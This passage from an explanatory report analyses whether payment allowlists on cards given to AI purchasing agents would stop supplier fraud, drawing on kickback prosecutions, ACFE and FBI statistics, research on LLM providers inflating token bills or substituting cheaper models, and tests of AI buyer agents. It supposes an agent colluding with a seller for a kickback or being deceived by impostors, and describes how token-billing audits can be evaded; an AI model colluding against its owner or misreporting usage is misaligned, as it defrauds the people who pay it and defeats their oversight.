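The official accounts contain no mention of any of these companies using a card with an allowlist, and the companies may have paid for much of what they bought by check or bank transfer. The table is based on the assumption that each company paid with such a card.

| Payment | Who paid | Result with an allowlist on the buyer's card |
|---|---|---|
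| False invoices from Tunnel, Barrel & Drum | Company 1 | Issuer approves |
| False invoices from Hartford Fibre Drum | Company 1 | Issuer declines only until someone adds Hartford |
| False invoices from American Pride | Company 1 | Issuer declines only until someone adds American Pride |
| Kickbacks to Sandpiper Enterprises and EDK Management | The drum suppliers | No effect |
| Invoices for Apple's own components | Apple | Issuer approves |
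| Sham invoices from Prasad's shell company | CTrends | No effect |
| Software contracts with Platfora and Sumo Logic | Netflix | Issuer declines only until someone adds each seller |
| Percentage payments to Unix Mercenary | Netenrich and VistaraIT | No effect |

The suppliers paid Sandpiper Enterprises and Unix Mercenary, so the buyers' issuers would never have received a request to pay either company. If the insiders had billed their employers directly, an allowlist would have blocked the payments, because Sandpiper did no business and neither company would have belonged on a list of drum or software suppliers. Stock options are even harder for an allowlist to catch, because Kail could profit from them without receiving any payment at the time of the contract.

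An allowlist would therefore have mattered mainly when a company added a new seller. For it to help, someone other than the insider would have had to approve the seller, using independent information. Such information is hard to get when the insider is the natural person to ask. DiNoto ran drum purchasing at the Maryland factories, so an employee in New York who wanted to know whether Hartford was a good supplier might well have called him. In the Netflix case, the engineers who disliked a product would have been a better source than the executive buying it.

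Removing Tunnel, Barrel & Drum could also have limited the loss, but Company 1 had little reason to remove a real wholesaler that delivered drums every week. Even an employee who suspected the wholesaler's bills might have hesitated to cut off a supplier that the factories needed.

An honest AI agent might do no better than Company 1's accounting department. The accountants paid invoices that the responsible manager had approved. An agent that gets its orders and delivery reports from the same manager would have the same false information. Its honesty would keep it from stealing, but it couldn't count the drums in Maryland to check the manager's reports.

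### What the ACFE study measured

Individual prosecutions show how kickback schemes work but not how typical their losses are. ACFE's 2026 survey covers many more cases. From July to September 2025, ACFE asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest workplace fraud they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses and used 2,402. For a response to be used, the investigation had to be complete and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud.

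Asking for each examiner's largest case probably raises the survey's typical loss, because smaller frauds drop out. Requiring a finished investigation excludes undiscovered frauds and those whose culprit remains unknown. The survey would have missed a scheme like the drum fraud for eight years.

ACFE divides workplace fraud into corruption, the theft or misuse of a company's assets, and false financial statements. It classifies invoice kickbacks as bribery, which is a form of corruption, and billing schemes, including those that use fictitious vendors, as a form of asset theft.

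| Measure | Corruption | Billing schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 45% | 21% |
| Median loss | $150,000 | $90,000 |
| Mean loss | $1,972,000 | $694,000 |
| Median duration | 12 months | 14 months |
| Median loss per month | $12,500 | $6,400 |

The means are far above the medians because a few cases were very large, even though ACFE reduced the most extreme losses before calculating the means. A company planning for a typical fraud should use the median, but one worried about a disastrous one should also look at the mean.

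Corruption includes conflicts of interest, bid rigging and extortion as well as kickbacks, and ACFE gives no separate figures for invoice kickbacks or fictitious vendors. The table therefore doesn't show that kickbacks are twice as common as fictitious vendors or that they cost $60,000 more.

The categories also overlap. Inflated invoices count as billing schemes, so an examiner could reasonably have recorded the drum case under both headings. Across the survey, 36% of cases (four in five of the corruption cases) combined corruption with the theft or misuse of assets, including 3% that also involved false financial statements. Adding 45% and 21% to get a total for fraud involving suppliers would count some cases twice and include others in which no supplier took part.

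ACFE's figures on the number of culprits bear more directly on kickbacks, since a kickback needs at least two people.

| Number of culprits | Share of cases | Median loss | Median loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $27,000 |

The median duration was 12 months in all three groups, so the larger groups stole faster rather than for longer. ACFE suggests that people working together can get around controls that would stop one person. The drum case fits this explanation, because the supplier wrote the false invoice and the manager who should have questioned it approved it. But the figures don't prove that adding an accomplice causes a larger loss. A large fraud may need more people, and senior employees may find it easier to recruit accomplices and to steal large sums.

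When the accomplices included a vendor, the median loss was $240,000, compared with $200,000 when they included other employees. The difference is modest, and a single case could involve both. Examiners reported that 17% of all culprits, and 29% of those in corruption cases, had been unusually close to a vendor or customer. ACFE reports a median loss of $300,000 in cases with this warning sign. The examiners knew who was guilty when they answered, so they may have seen an ordinary business friendship as suspicious.

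ACFE asked about 18 safeguards, such as surprise audits and staff training, but not about restricting payments to approved sellers, so its survey can't be used to compare companies with and without allowlists. An allowlist could also change the types of fraud that occur without reducing the number of cases. An employee who can't bill through a fictitious vendor may give up, or may look for a real supplier willing to take part.

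## Overbilling by a seller acting alone

A seller can overbill a buyer whose employees and agent are all honest if none of them can tell that the bill is too high. With no accomplice, the seller pays no kickback and keeps the whole excess, and investigators have no secret payments to trace.

In the earlier example, the packaging manufacturer might make boxes to the company's own design, which leaves the company without a reference price. The cloud-hosting provider measures usage on its own machines, so the company has no independent count. If no other seller has the product, a buyer may also pay a price it suspects is too high.

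Fraud involves deception, such as billing for work the seller never did or passing off a cheap product as an expensive one. A high price alone is not fraud, because a seller can usually ask what it likes, and a buyer who accepts the price normally has no claim to the difference. An allowlist doesn't stop an approved seller from doing either, and the excess is already part of the amount the issuer approves, unlike in an over-capture.

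### Aircraft parts from a sole supplier

TransDigm makes components for commercial and military aircraft and sells spare parts to the US Defense Department. In *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019), the department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) examined whether the prices of those parts were fair and reasonable. The audit covered 47 parts that the department had bought for $29.7 million between January 2015 and January 2017, according to *Congress Calls for Comprehensive Audit of Contractor's Sales to Defense Department* (2019).

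TransDigm had earned excess profit on 46 of the 47 parts. Censer (2019) reported in *DOD IG finds TransDigm earned $16 million in excess profit* that the department paid $26.2 million for those 46, of which $16.1 million was excess profit. By the auditors' standard, a reasonable total would have been about $10.1 million, so the department paid roughly 2.6 times that amount. The sample was small and the audit followed letters from members of Congress, so the ratio may not hold for TransDigm's other sales.

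The department's buyers were professionals, but they had little to compare the prices with. DoD OIG explains that contracting officers can judge a price by competing quotes or by what the department paid before. A part with only one supplier has no competing quotes. Past prices don't help much either, because the same supplier set them, and an excessive price one year makes the same price look normal the next.

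The buyers could also have compared the price with the cost of making the part. US law requires contractors to provide certified cost data only for contracts above a certain value. Defense Daily reports that more than 95% of TransDigm's contracts with the department between January 2017 and June 2019 fell below that threshold. In testimony to Congress, DoD OIG (2019) criticized the company's unwillingness to share cost data, but said the pricing problem was not limited to TransDigm.

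None of this made the sales fraudulent. Inside Government Contracts' *When Compliance Is Not Enough* (2019) notes that the auditors found TransDigm and the contracting officers had fully complied with the law on cost data. TransDigm later repaid the $16.1 million, according to Inside Defense, but lawmakers asked for a second audit.

| | 2019 audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Period of purchases | January 2015 to January 2017 | January 2017 to June 2019 |
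| Parts examined | 47 | 107 |
| Parts with excess profit | 46 | 105 |
| Excess profit | $16.1 million | $20.8 million |

In the second audit, DoD OIG counted any profit above 15% as excess. TransDigm objected that the auditors had ignored real costs and calculated profit as a percentage of cost instead of revenue. It also said the department had paid less than commercial customers paid for similar parts.

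Measuring profit against cost or against revenue makes little difference to the size of the excess. Suppose a part costs $100 to make and sells for $200, so the profit is 100% of the cost and 50% of the revenue. A 15% profit on cost gives a price of $115, and a 15% profit on revenue gives about $118, so the excess is over $80 either way. The argument about costs matters more. If the part cost $150 once the company's other expenses were included, most of the excess would disappear. A buyer without access to the seller's accounts can't settle that argument, and neither can an agent that sees only the quoted price.

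### Overpayment without a bribe

Buyers can also overpay for ordinary goods that many companies sell. In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) found that some Italian public bodies systematically paid more than others for equivalent standardized goods.

The economists wanted to know how much of this came from corruption. They called overpayment "active waste" if the official making the decision benefits from it, for example through a bribe, and "passive waste" if the official gains nothing, as when red tape makes purchasing inefficient.

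Either kind of waste can cause high prices, so Bandiera and colleagues checked whether the public bodies that paid them were more or less likely to use a national procurement agency, which offered another way to buy. An official who takes bribes from a favoured supplier has a reason to avoid the agency, because buying through it would cut out the supplier and the bribe. An honest official who is bad at purchasing has no such reason and may welcome a better deal. Bandiera and colleagues concluded that passive waste, such as poor purchasing by honest officials, explained most of the variation in prices.

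A company that gives an agent a card could therefore still overpay even if it had no corrupt employees. An honest agent that orders from the first approved seller with the right product could waste money in the same passive way. But the study measured what buyers paid, not whether sellers deceived them. Some of the expensive suppliers may have charged the same high price to anyone who didn't negotiate.

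### Prices that change between orders

A buyer can approve a seller's terms without agreeing to a particular price. *Turning Public Money into Amazon's Profits* (2025), a report from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, examines what local governments pay on Amazon Business, Amazon's platform for companies and public bodies. It uses purchasing records from 128 US cities, counties and school districts that serve 51 million people. According to Common Dreams, the report estimates that local governments and school districts spent $2.2 billion with Amazon in 2023.

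Public bodies traditionally have suppliers compete for fixed-price contracts. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Amazon's Growing Role in Public Purchasing Shows the Dangers of Algorithmic Pricing* that thousands of local governments have instead signed agreements under which Amazon's prices can change at any time. One agreement includes the sentence, "This contract will not need to be amended when prices fluctuate." Mitchell says that buyers pay widely varying prices as a result.

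Suppose an agent buys a case of paper from such a seller for $40 in March and the same case for $52 in April. If the April order and invoice are both for $52 and the paper arrives, the company's records match. Under a fixed-price contract, an employee could reject the April invoice because it exceeds the agreed price. When prices change, the employee has no agreed price to enforce and would have to compare the $52 with prices from past orders or other shops.

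ILSR argues that Amazon has driven up costs for governments. The institute campaigns against Amazon's dominance and publishes advice on how local governments can "break up" with the company, so its estimate of the harm needs independent confirmation. Senator Warren's office (2026) repeated the findings when it questioned Amazon in March, but this doesn't confirm them independently. The variation in prices is also lawful in itself, since Amazon shows the buyer a price, the buyer accepts it, and the goods arrive.

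### How a token bill can grow

Agents often buy digital services that charge by usage, such as access to a language model. Language models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or symbols. The provider usually charges a fixed price per token and tells the buyer how many the model used. The buyer can't check this count from the text it receives, because the same text can be divided into tokens in different ways.

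*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) illustrates this with a model that answers a question with the word "Damascus". The model generates two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could claim that it generated four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge the buyer twice as much for the same word.

The table shows the bill for a million such answers at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The last column instead uses a price per character, set so that an honest seller's bill stays the same.

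| Tokens the provider reports | Tokens per answer | Bill at $10 per million tokens | Bill at $2.50 per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam, ascus | 2 | $20 | $20 |
| Da, ma, s, cus | 4 | $40 | $20 |

The provider's computing costs depend on the two tokens the model actually generated, so the other $20 is almost pure profit. Competition can strengthen the incentive to overbill. A provider that advertises a 20% discount and reports 25% more tokens earns the same amount per answer as an honest rival, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and its lower advertised price attracts more customers. An agent that chooses the approved seller with the lowest price per token would pick the dishonest provider and save nothing.

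A buyer might catch the fraud if the provider had to reveal how likely the model was to produce each token, because an odd split like "Da", "ma", "s", "cus" would look suspicious. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a provider doesn't need the longest split to make money. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits some tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true tokens if it isn't.

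The researchers tested the program on 600 prompts with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They counted a split as plausible only if the model could have generated every token in it under the provider's settings. The program overcharged by up to 11.2% with the loosest of three settings, which allowed the widest range of tokens, and by up to 1.8% and 0.28% with the two stricter ones. It worked when the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, was above 1.0, as it might be for creative writing. A provider would have less room to overcharge an agent that used a lower temperature for routine work.

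These experiments show that a provider could profit by overbilling in this way. The researchers simulated the dishonest provider and did not find a real company doing this.

They propose charging by the character, as in the last column of the table. They proved that if a provider prices each token separately and adds up the prices, it has no incentive to report a false split only when the price depends on the characters in the text. The buyer can then check the quantity by counting characters. The provider's costs still depend on tokens, so its profit varies from answer to answer, but it can keep its average profit the same by setting the character price from the average number of tokens per character. Charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from making answers longer than necessary, and the buyer can't count characters in text that the provider keeps hidden.

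### An audit that adds up small discrepancies

A single inflated count proves little, because an honest model sometimes uses an unusual split. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test that accumulates evidence over many answers. An independent auditor sends prompts to the provider and compares each reported token count with the average number of tokens the model would use to write the same text. The auditor keeps a score, M, that starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

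new M = old M × (1 + λE)

E is the reported count minus the estimated average, and λ controls how strongly each answer affects the score. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and the score does not rise on average. The auditor accuses the provider if the score passes 20, which limits the chance of accusing an honest provider to at most 5%.

For the Llama model, the researchers set λ to 0.07. If every answer contained one extra token, the score would grow by 7% each time and pass 20 after 45 answers. With three extra tokens per answer, it would pass 20 after 16. Real answers vary, so the score moves up and down on the way.

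In the experiments, the test caught the dishonest providers in every case, after fewer than about 70 answers. It produced no false positives in 150 audits of each of three honest providers. All the providers were simulated, and the dishonest ones used only two methods of false reporting. The auditor needs access to the model's probabilities, which a company with a secret model may refuse to give. But buyers can save old answers and token counts for the auditor, so a provider can't avoid detection by becoming honest when the audit begins.

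### Reasoning that the buyer cannot see

Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Providers often hide this reasoning but still charge for its tokens. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o1 and o3, where the buyer sees only a short summary but pays for the full reasoning. Providers have legitimate reasons to hide it, such as preventing competitors from using it to train similar models. But without the full text, the buyer can't count the tokens and must accept the provider's figure.

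The sums can be large. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) cites a test run of o3 that cost $66,772, more than 60% of it for hidden reasoning. That share is about $40,000, and misreporting 30% of it would be worth about $12,000. This overcharge is hypothetical, and the paper does not accuse OpenAI of overbilling for the run.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes between a provider that reports too many tokens and one that pads the reasoning with irrelevant text. Padding is harder to challenge because the model did produce the tokens billed. A buyer would have to show that the extra reasoning was useless, but even an honest provider's model can reason at length without improving its answer.

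Researchers have proposed two kinds of check for hidden reasoning. *Predictive Auditing* uses only the question and the answer to estimate how much reasoning the answer should have needed, then compares the estimate with the bill. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider commits to a coded record of its reasoning, and an outside auditor checks the number of tokens and whether samples of the reasoning relate to the answer. Its best success rate in detecting inflated counts was 94.7%.

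Those figures may not hold against a provider that knows how the audit works. Hoque and colleagues tested both of these audits and the score-based one, and a dishonest provider could inflate its token counts undetected under all three. They argue that an auditor needs evidence the provider doesn't control, such as a third party's rerun of the same request.

### A cheaper model under the same name

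A provider can also report the right number of tokens but use the wrong model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who pays for a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and receives answers from a version with 8 billion. The smaller model costs less to run and may answer easy questions just as well. According to the paper, substitution can be unintentional, so finding the wrong model doesn't by itself prove fraud.

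The provider can substitute a cheaper model for only some of the requests. Suppose a batch of requests costs it $10 to run on the advertised model and $1 on the cheaper one. Sending a fifth of the requests to the cheaper model reduces its cost to $8.20, while the buyer still pays the full price. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this "dilution".

A buyer can't detect partial substitution from any single answer, according to *API-TAIL* (2026). The paper proposes a test that searches a batch of answers for ones the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The test has to allow for legitimate differences between providers, such as temperature settings or default instructions to the model. Those differences tend to shift the whole batch, while a substitute model produces odd answers scattered among normal ones.

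### Tests of real resellers

Some buyers access models through gateways, which resell many companies' models through one account. A company could approve one gateway and let its agent use dozens of models. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways as an ordinary customer would.

Researchers trained software to recognize which of 24 models had written an answer. It attributed 97% of answers from OpenAI's official GPT-5 service to GPT-5. The figure was 13% at one gateway, 89% at another, and between 92% and 97% at four others. A low score suggests that a gateway used another model, though its settings or added instructions could also have changed the answers.

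Lin and colleagues also checked the gateways' bills. They held the same 25-turn conversation five times with each model, then compared the charge with the gateway's reported token counts multiplied by its published prices. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, eight of the ten gateways charged the expected amount. The other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%.

Unlike the simulations, this is evidence of actual overbilling, but it doesn't show whether the gateways did it deliberately. A mistake in the billing software or an undisclosed fee could have the same effect. The comparison also relies on the gateways' own token counts, so a gateway that inflated the count and then applied the right price would pass. One gateway that passed reported 365,097 output tokens for the conversation, while the official service reported 201,060, though the gateway's answers may have been longer.

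Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that offer AI models in countries where the official services are unavailable. They tested 24 model services from three popular resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84% correctly through the official service but only about 37% through the resellers. They say a failed check supports a suspicion that the seller substituted another model, but doesn't prove it or show the seller's intent. They found 17 unofficial resellers in all, 15 of them run by individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves. A company that investigates sellers before approving them would have good reason to leave those 15 off its allowlist.

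Resellers can also misreport which requests they handled. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a broker that bills twice for one genuine request and omits another. Each receipt is valid and the total adds up, so a buyer who checks receipts one at a time would miss the duplicate.

The system gives every request its own identifier, and the broker and the model provider both sign a record when the request passes between them. An auditor then matches each request the provider accepted to exactly one receipt. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 false bills, even though every one carried valid signatures. The signing and checking added 54 to 66 milliseconds per request, which would hardly slow an agent. However, the broker and the provider both have to adopt the system, and a buyer with only a card and an allowlist can't make them.

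## Marketplaces, hijacked seller accounts and impersonated suppliers

A company that approves a model gateway also allows the AI providers behind it, and may not know which one handles a request. The approved name can also differ from the business that supplies the goods or receives the money in ordinary purchases. A marketplace takes payment for many independent sellers, an intruder can take over a real seller's account, and an impostor can collect money in a supplier's name.

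### Marketplaces and payment intermediaries

Suppose the company in the earlier example replaces its office-supplies dealer with Amazon. Amazon sells its own goods and lists those of thousands of independent sellers. If Amazon collects the payment and passes the money to the seller, the issuer sees a charge from Amazon whichever seller ships the ink.

Locking a card to a merchant's name doesn't solve this. Some merchant-locked cards treat "Amazon.com" and "AMAZON MKTPL" as the same merchant, and even a lock that accepted only one of these names wouldn't identify the seller.

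This makes fictitious vendor fraud possible again. A thief whose consultancy isn't on the allowlist could open a shop on the marketplace, list a box of paper for $4,000 and have a corrupted agent order it. The thief would have to pass the marketplace's own checks on new sellers, but the budget owner would never have to approve the shop.

Merchant IDs may be more precise than names. If a marketplace has a separate ID for each seller, as Galileo describes, a company could approve one seller and exclude the others. If the marketplace charges every order under a single ID, the ID doesn't distinguish between sellers any better than the name does.

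Approving a payment company such as PayPal or Square creates the same problem. The Geological Survey worker described earlier paid himself through PayPal accounts for three fake vendors. An allowlist that included "PayPal" would have let those charges through if the issuer had checked only the payment company's name. The list needs to name the seller behind the payment company.

### Seller controls on Amazon Business

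The issuer may not know which seller filled an order, so the marketplace is the natural place to restrict sellers. Amazon Business lets a customer's administrator set rules for what employees buy. Its *Guided Buying Update* (2024) introduced policies to restrict or block individual sellers, and *How to configure Guided Buying* (2025) adds a policy to prefer individual sellers. All three policies require a paid Business Prime membership.

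| Policy | Effect on the seller's products |
|---|---|
| Prefer | Buyers find them more easily |
| Restrict | Buyers see a warning badge, and the administrator can require approval for a purchase |
| Block | Search results leave them out |

Only customers with the Enterprise membership can block a seller of their choice. None of the policies in the 2025 guide limits purchases to a few named sellers. Blocking has the same weakness as a blocklist on a card, and a warning badge is even weaker because an agent might ignore it.

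Requiring a person's approval comes closer to an allowlist. The administrator can require approval for orders above a set amount, and with a low threshold, an employee would review nearly every order and could check the seller. According to Amazon Business' *Buying Policies and Approvals*, approvers have seven days to respond, or 14 with some memberships. The employee therefore has time to judge the seller, which an issuer cannot do in its two-second window, but the agent loses much of its speed.

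These policies cover only purchases through the company's Amazon Business account. An agent that could open an ordinary Amazon account might avoid the policies by using the same card there, because the issuer would still see a charge from Amazon. The company would have to prevent this by controlling which accounts the agent can use.

### Intruders in a real seller's account

An intruder who gets into a real seller's account takes over its name, its sales record and its place on customers' allowlists. The acquirer assigns the merchant ID, so changing the prices or bank details in the seller's shop doesn't change the ID.

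Hackers broke into about 100 Amazon seller accounts between May and October 2018 and sent cash from sales and loans to their own bank accounts, according to a UK court filing by Amazon described in *Amazon Merchants Hit by Extensive Six-Month Fraud* (Browning, 2019). Amazon believed the hackers had replaced the sellers' bank details on Seller Central, the site where sellers manage their accounts. Amazon didn't explain in the filing how they did this, and the total they stole is unclear.

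KBS World's *Around 100 Accounts of AliExpress Korea Sellers Hacked in October* reports that hackers stole 8.6 billion won (about $5.8 million) in a similar attack on AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace. The average loss was about $58,000 per account. The hackers got in by exploiting flaws in the one-time passwords that sellers used to recover their accounts. AliExpress began investigating after sellers complained that their payments hadn't arrived properly.

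Sellers are well placed to notice this kind of theft because the missing money is theirs. A buyer may notice nothing, since an honest seller who doesn't yet know about the theft will probably still ship the order. The buyer loses out if the seller stops shipping or the intruder also changes what the shop sells.

In 2017, hackers logged in to Amazon sellers' accounts with passwords from other companies' data breaches, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon's third-party sellers 'targeted by hackers' using stolen passwords from dark web*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. They changed the sellers' bank details and advertised non-existent products at huge discounts. An agent that looks for the lowest price among approved sellers would tend to choose such an offer.

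The table shows what could happen if an intruder took over the shop of the office-supplies dealer on the allowlist and redirected its income to another bank account.

| What else the intruder changes | What the buyer receives | Who loses money at first | Issuer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The goods at the usual price | The dealer | Approves |
| The price of ink, from $99 to $149 | The goods, for $50 too much | The buyer and the dealer | Approves |
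| The listings, by adding a printer that doesn't exist | Nothing | The buyer | Approves |

A spending limit on the card would cap the buyer's loss in the last two rows. The buyer can also dispute a charge for a printer that never arrives, but the $149 order is harder to dispute because the agent accepted the price and the ink arrived.

Large institutional buyers face the same danger outside marketplaces. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Found Guilty of Conspiracy to Steal Payments* (2022) describes a fraud against a company that supplied jet fuel to US troops. An employee in New Jersey used a government computer system to deal with the government on the company's behalf. In 2018, conspirators sent emails that led suppliers, including this employee, to a copy of a government website, where the conspirators collected their login details. The conspirators then used those details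 to make changes in the government's systems and divert payments.

On October 10, 2018, the Defense Department sent $23.5 million that it owed a real fuel supplier to a used-car dealership's bank account. The strongest check came from the dealership's bank, which refused to release all of the funds. One conspirator then emailed the dealer an altered government contract to show the bank. This wasn't a card payment, but it shows that a buyer can deal with the right supplier and still pay a thief if someone has changed the supplier's details in the buyer's own system.

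### A real shop with a false checkout

An intruder can also redirect a seller's customers without touching the seller's payment account. iTnews' *Shopify tells Australian store to stay shut after hijacked extensions divert shoppers* reports on an attack through add-on software for Shopify, a service that many online shops run on. Someone broke into an internal tool at Logbase, which makes one of these add-ons, and inserted malicious code into some stores' settings. A customer of WAGD, which sells dog harnesses, landed on a fake checkout page.

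HulkApps, which makes another add-on, disclosed a similar attack in which the code cancelled the shopper's click on the checkout button and opened a lookalike payment page. An agent could visit the correct web address, choose a genuine product and still enter its card number on the thief's page.

An allowlist works better here than against a hijacked seller account. If the thief charges the card through a new merchant account, an issuer that compares merchant IDs will decline the charge. If the thief only saves the card number for later, it is of little use except at the approved sellers. WAGD's owner learned of the attack from a customer who happened to work in technology and sent her screenshots. An agent whose charge is declined at a familiar shop could give a similar warning, if someone reads its error reports.

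### How Google and Facebook paid a false supplier

Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, took part in one of the largest known supplier impersonations without breaking into the supplier's accounts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* describes how he and others got two US internet companies to wire more than $120 million between about 2013 and 2015. Prosecutors didn't name the companies, but *Facebook and Google Were Victims of $100M Payment Scam* (Roberts, 2017) identified them and their supplier, Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese manufacturer that sold them servers.

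The fraud had four steps:

1. Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as the manufacturer and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus.
2. Employees and agents of Google and Facebook received emails that appeared to come from the manufacturer's staff. The emails told them to send the money they owed the manufacturer to the new accounts.
3. The companies wired the money, and Rimasauskas had it moved quickly to other accounts, some of them in Slovakia, Hungary and Hong Kong.
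4. He supplied banks with forged invoices, contracts and letters that seemed to come from Google and Facebook, to explain why such large sums were arriving.

The debts were for genuine goods and services, so checking whether Google had ordered and received the equipment wouldn't have exposed the fraud. Comparing the supplier's name with the name on the bank account wouldn't have exposed it either, because they were the same. An employee could have discovered that the bank details were wrong by calling Quanta on a number already on file.

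*Scammer Gets Five Years for $120 Million Theft From Facebook and Google* (Dolmetsch, 2019) cites a person familiar with the case who said about $23 million came from Google in 2013 and about $98 million from Facebook in 2015. Google told Roberts that it had recouped the funds, and Facebook said it had recovered most of its money soon afterwards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Arrested For Theft Of Over $100 Million* credits the companies and their banks with acting quickly.

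In December 2019, a judge sentenced Rimasauskas to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $49.7 million and pay about $26.5 million in restitution. His accomplices remained unidentified. His lawyer said prosecutors had failed to convince the judge that Rimasauskas was the mastermind.

### What a merchant-locked card would have blocked

A merchant-locked card would have blocked the fraud as Rimasauskas carried it out, but only if the card had been the companies' sole means of paying Quanta. The emails gave bank account details, and a card can't send a wire transfer, so an agent with only a card could not have followed the instructions even if it believed them. It might still have forwarded them to an employee with access to the company's bank account, and the card's restrictions would not have applied to a payment from that account.

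An impostor who knew that the buyer paid by card could have adapted the scheme by opening a merchant account for the Latvian company. The table covers the case where the real Quanta was already on the buyer's allowlist.

| Impostor's request | Card that matches names | Card that matches merchant IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Wire the money to a new bank account | Card can't make the payment | Card can't make the payment |
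| Pay the Latvian company by card | Issuer may approve | Issuer declines |
| Add a "new" merchant ID to the list, then pay by card | Issuer may approve | Issuer approves |

A business that matches names could also check the seller's country. A charge from Latvia would look odd for a Taiwanese supplier, though a large manufacturer might legitimately collect money through a foreign subsidiary.

The last row is closest to what happened. The companies' staff accepted new bank details for more than $120 million of payments, so they might also have accepted a new merchant ID. A request to change an ID seems routine because real suppliers do change theirs. An employee should therefore confirm the request with the supplier before anyone edits the list.

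A spending limit would still have reduced the damage. An impostor on the example company's allowlist could take about $10,000 in a month, apart from any over-capture. Google and Facebook regularly did multimillion-dollar business with their supplier, so a card limit high enough to pay it would have left far more at risk.

### FBI figures for business email compromise

The FBI classes frauds like the one against Google and Facebook as business email compromise. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 such complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion. Only investment fraud caused larger losses. Nacha's *FBI's IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) gives 21,442 complaints and losses of close to $2.8 billion for 2024, so complaints rose by about 16% in a year and losses by roughly a tenth.

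The category covers scams against businesses or individuals who work with suppliers or regularly make wire transfers. The criminals use trickery or hacking to compromise email accounts, phone numbers or virtual meetings and cause an unauthorized transfer of money. The total doesn't separate money sent to false suppliers from money sent to other impostors, such as someone posing as the victim's boss.

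Two other categories in the report are also relevant to an agent that shops with a card.

| Category | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,047 million | $123,000 |
| Non-payment or non-delivery | 56,478 | $503 million | $8,900 |
| Credit card or check fraud | 18,774 | $283 million | $15,100 |

The FBI's non-delivery category includes goods that never arrive and goods of lower quality than the buyer paid for. An allowlist doesn't prevent either when the seller is approved. The category also counts sellers who shipped goods and weren't paid, so it overstates buyers' losses. The FBI assigns each complaint to one category, so a fraud involving both a false supplier and a missing delivery would appear in only one row.

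These are reported losses, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, points out that an unknown number of victims never report the crime. A few very large thefts can also raise the averages.

The report has no category for hijacked seller accounts. It mentions about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, with losses of $359.7 million, but the warning it links to is about criminals who pose as a bank's support staff. A seller whose payouts went to a thief might have reported the theft as a personal data breach or identity theft, or might have told only the marketplace.

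## How AI buyers behave towards dishonest sellers

A seller could deceive an AI agent that holds a company card, much as an impostor's emails deceived staff at Google and Facebook into paying him. The agent could also join a seller in cheating its owner, much as DiNoto approved false drum invoices for a share of the proceeds. Several experiments have tested how easily people and sellers can fool AI agents that run shops or buy goods. There seems to be no published test of whether an AI buyer would take a bribe, so the evidence on that is indirect.

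### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which AI agents do both the buying and the selling (*Magentic Marketplace*, 2025). Each buying agent receives a customer's request, such as a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, gets offers and pays for one. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

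The researchers scored each purchase by what the customer gained:

gain = value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Suppose the flautas cost $11 on average, so the value is $22. An agent that pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12 for its customer. If the restaurant lacks the required outdoor seating, the customer loses the whole $10.

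When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and longer lists of results made their choices worse still. With 100 results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do. A short allowlist could help an agent choose well by giving it fewer sellers to compare, if the person who compiled the list picked suitable ones.

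The agents' worst bias was towards the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. In its least biased result, GPT-4.1 still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

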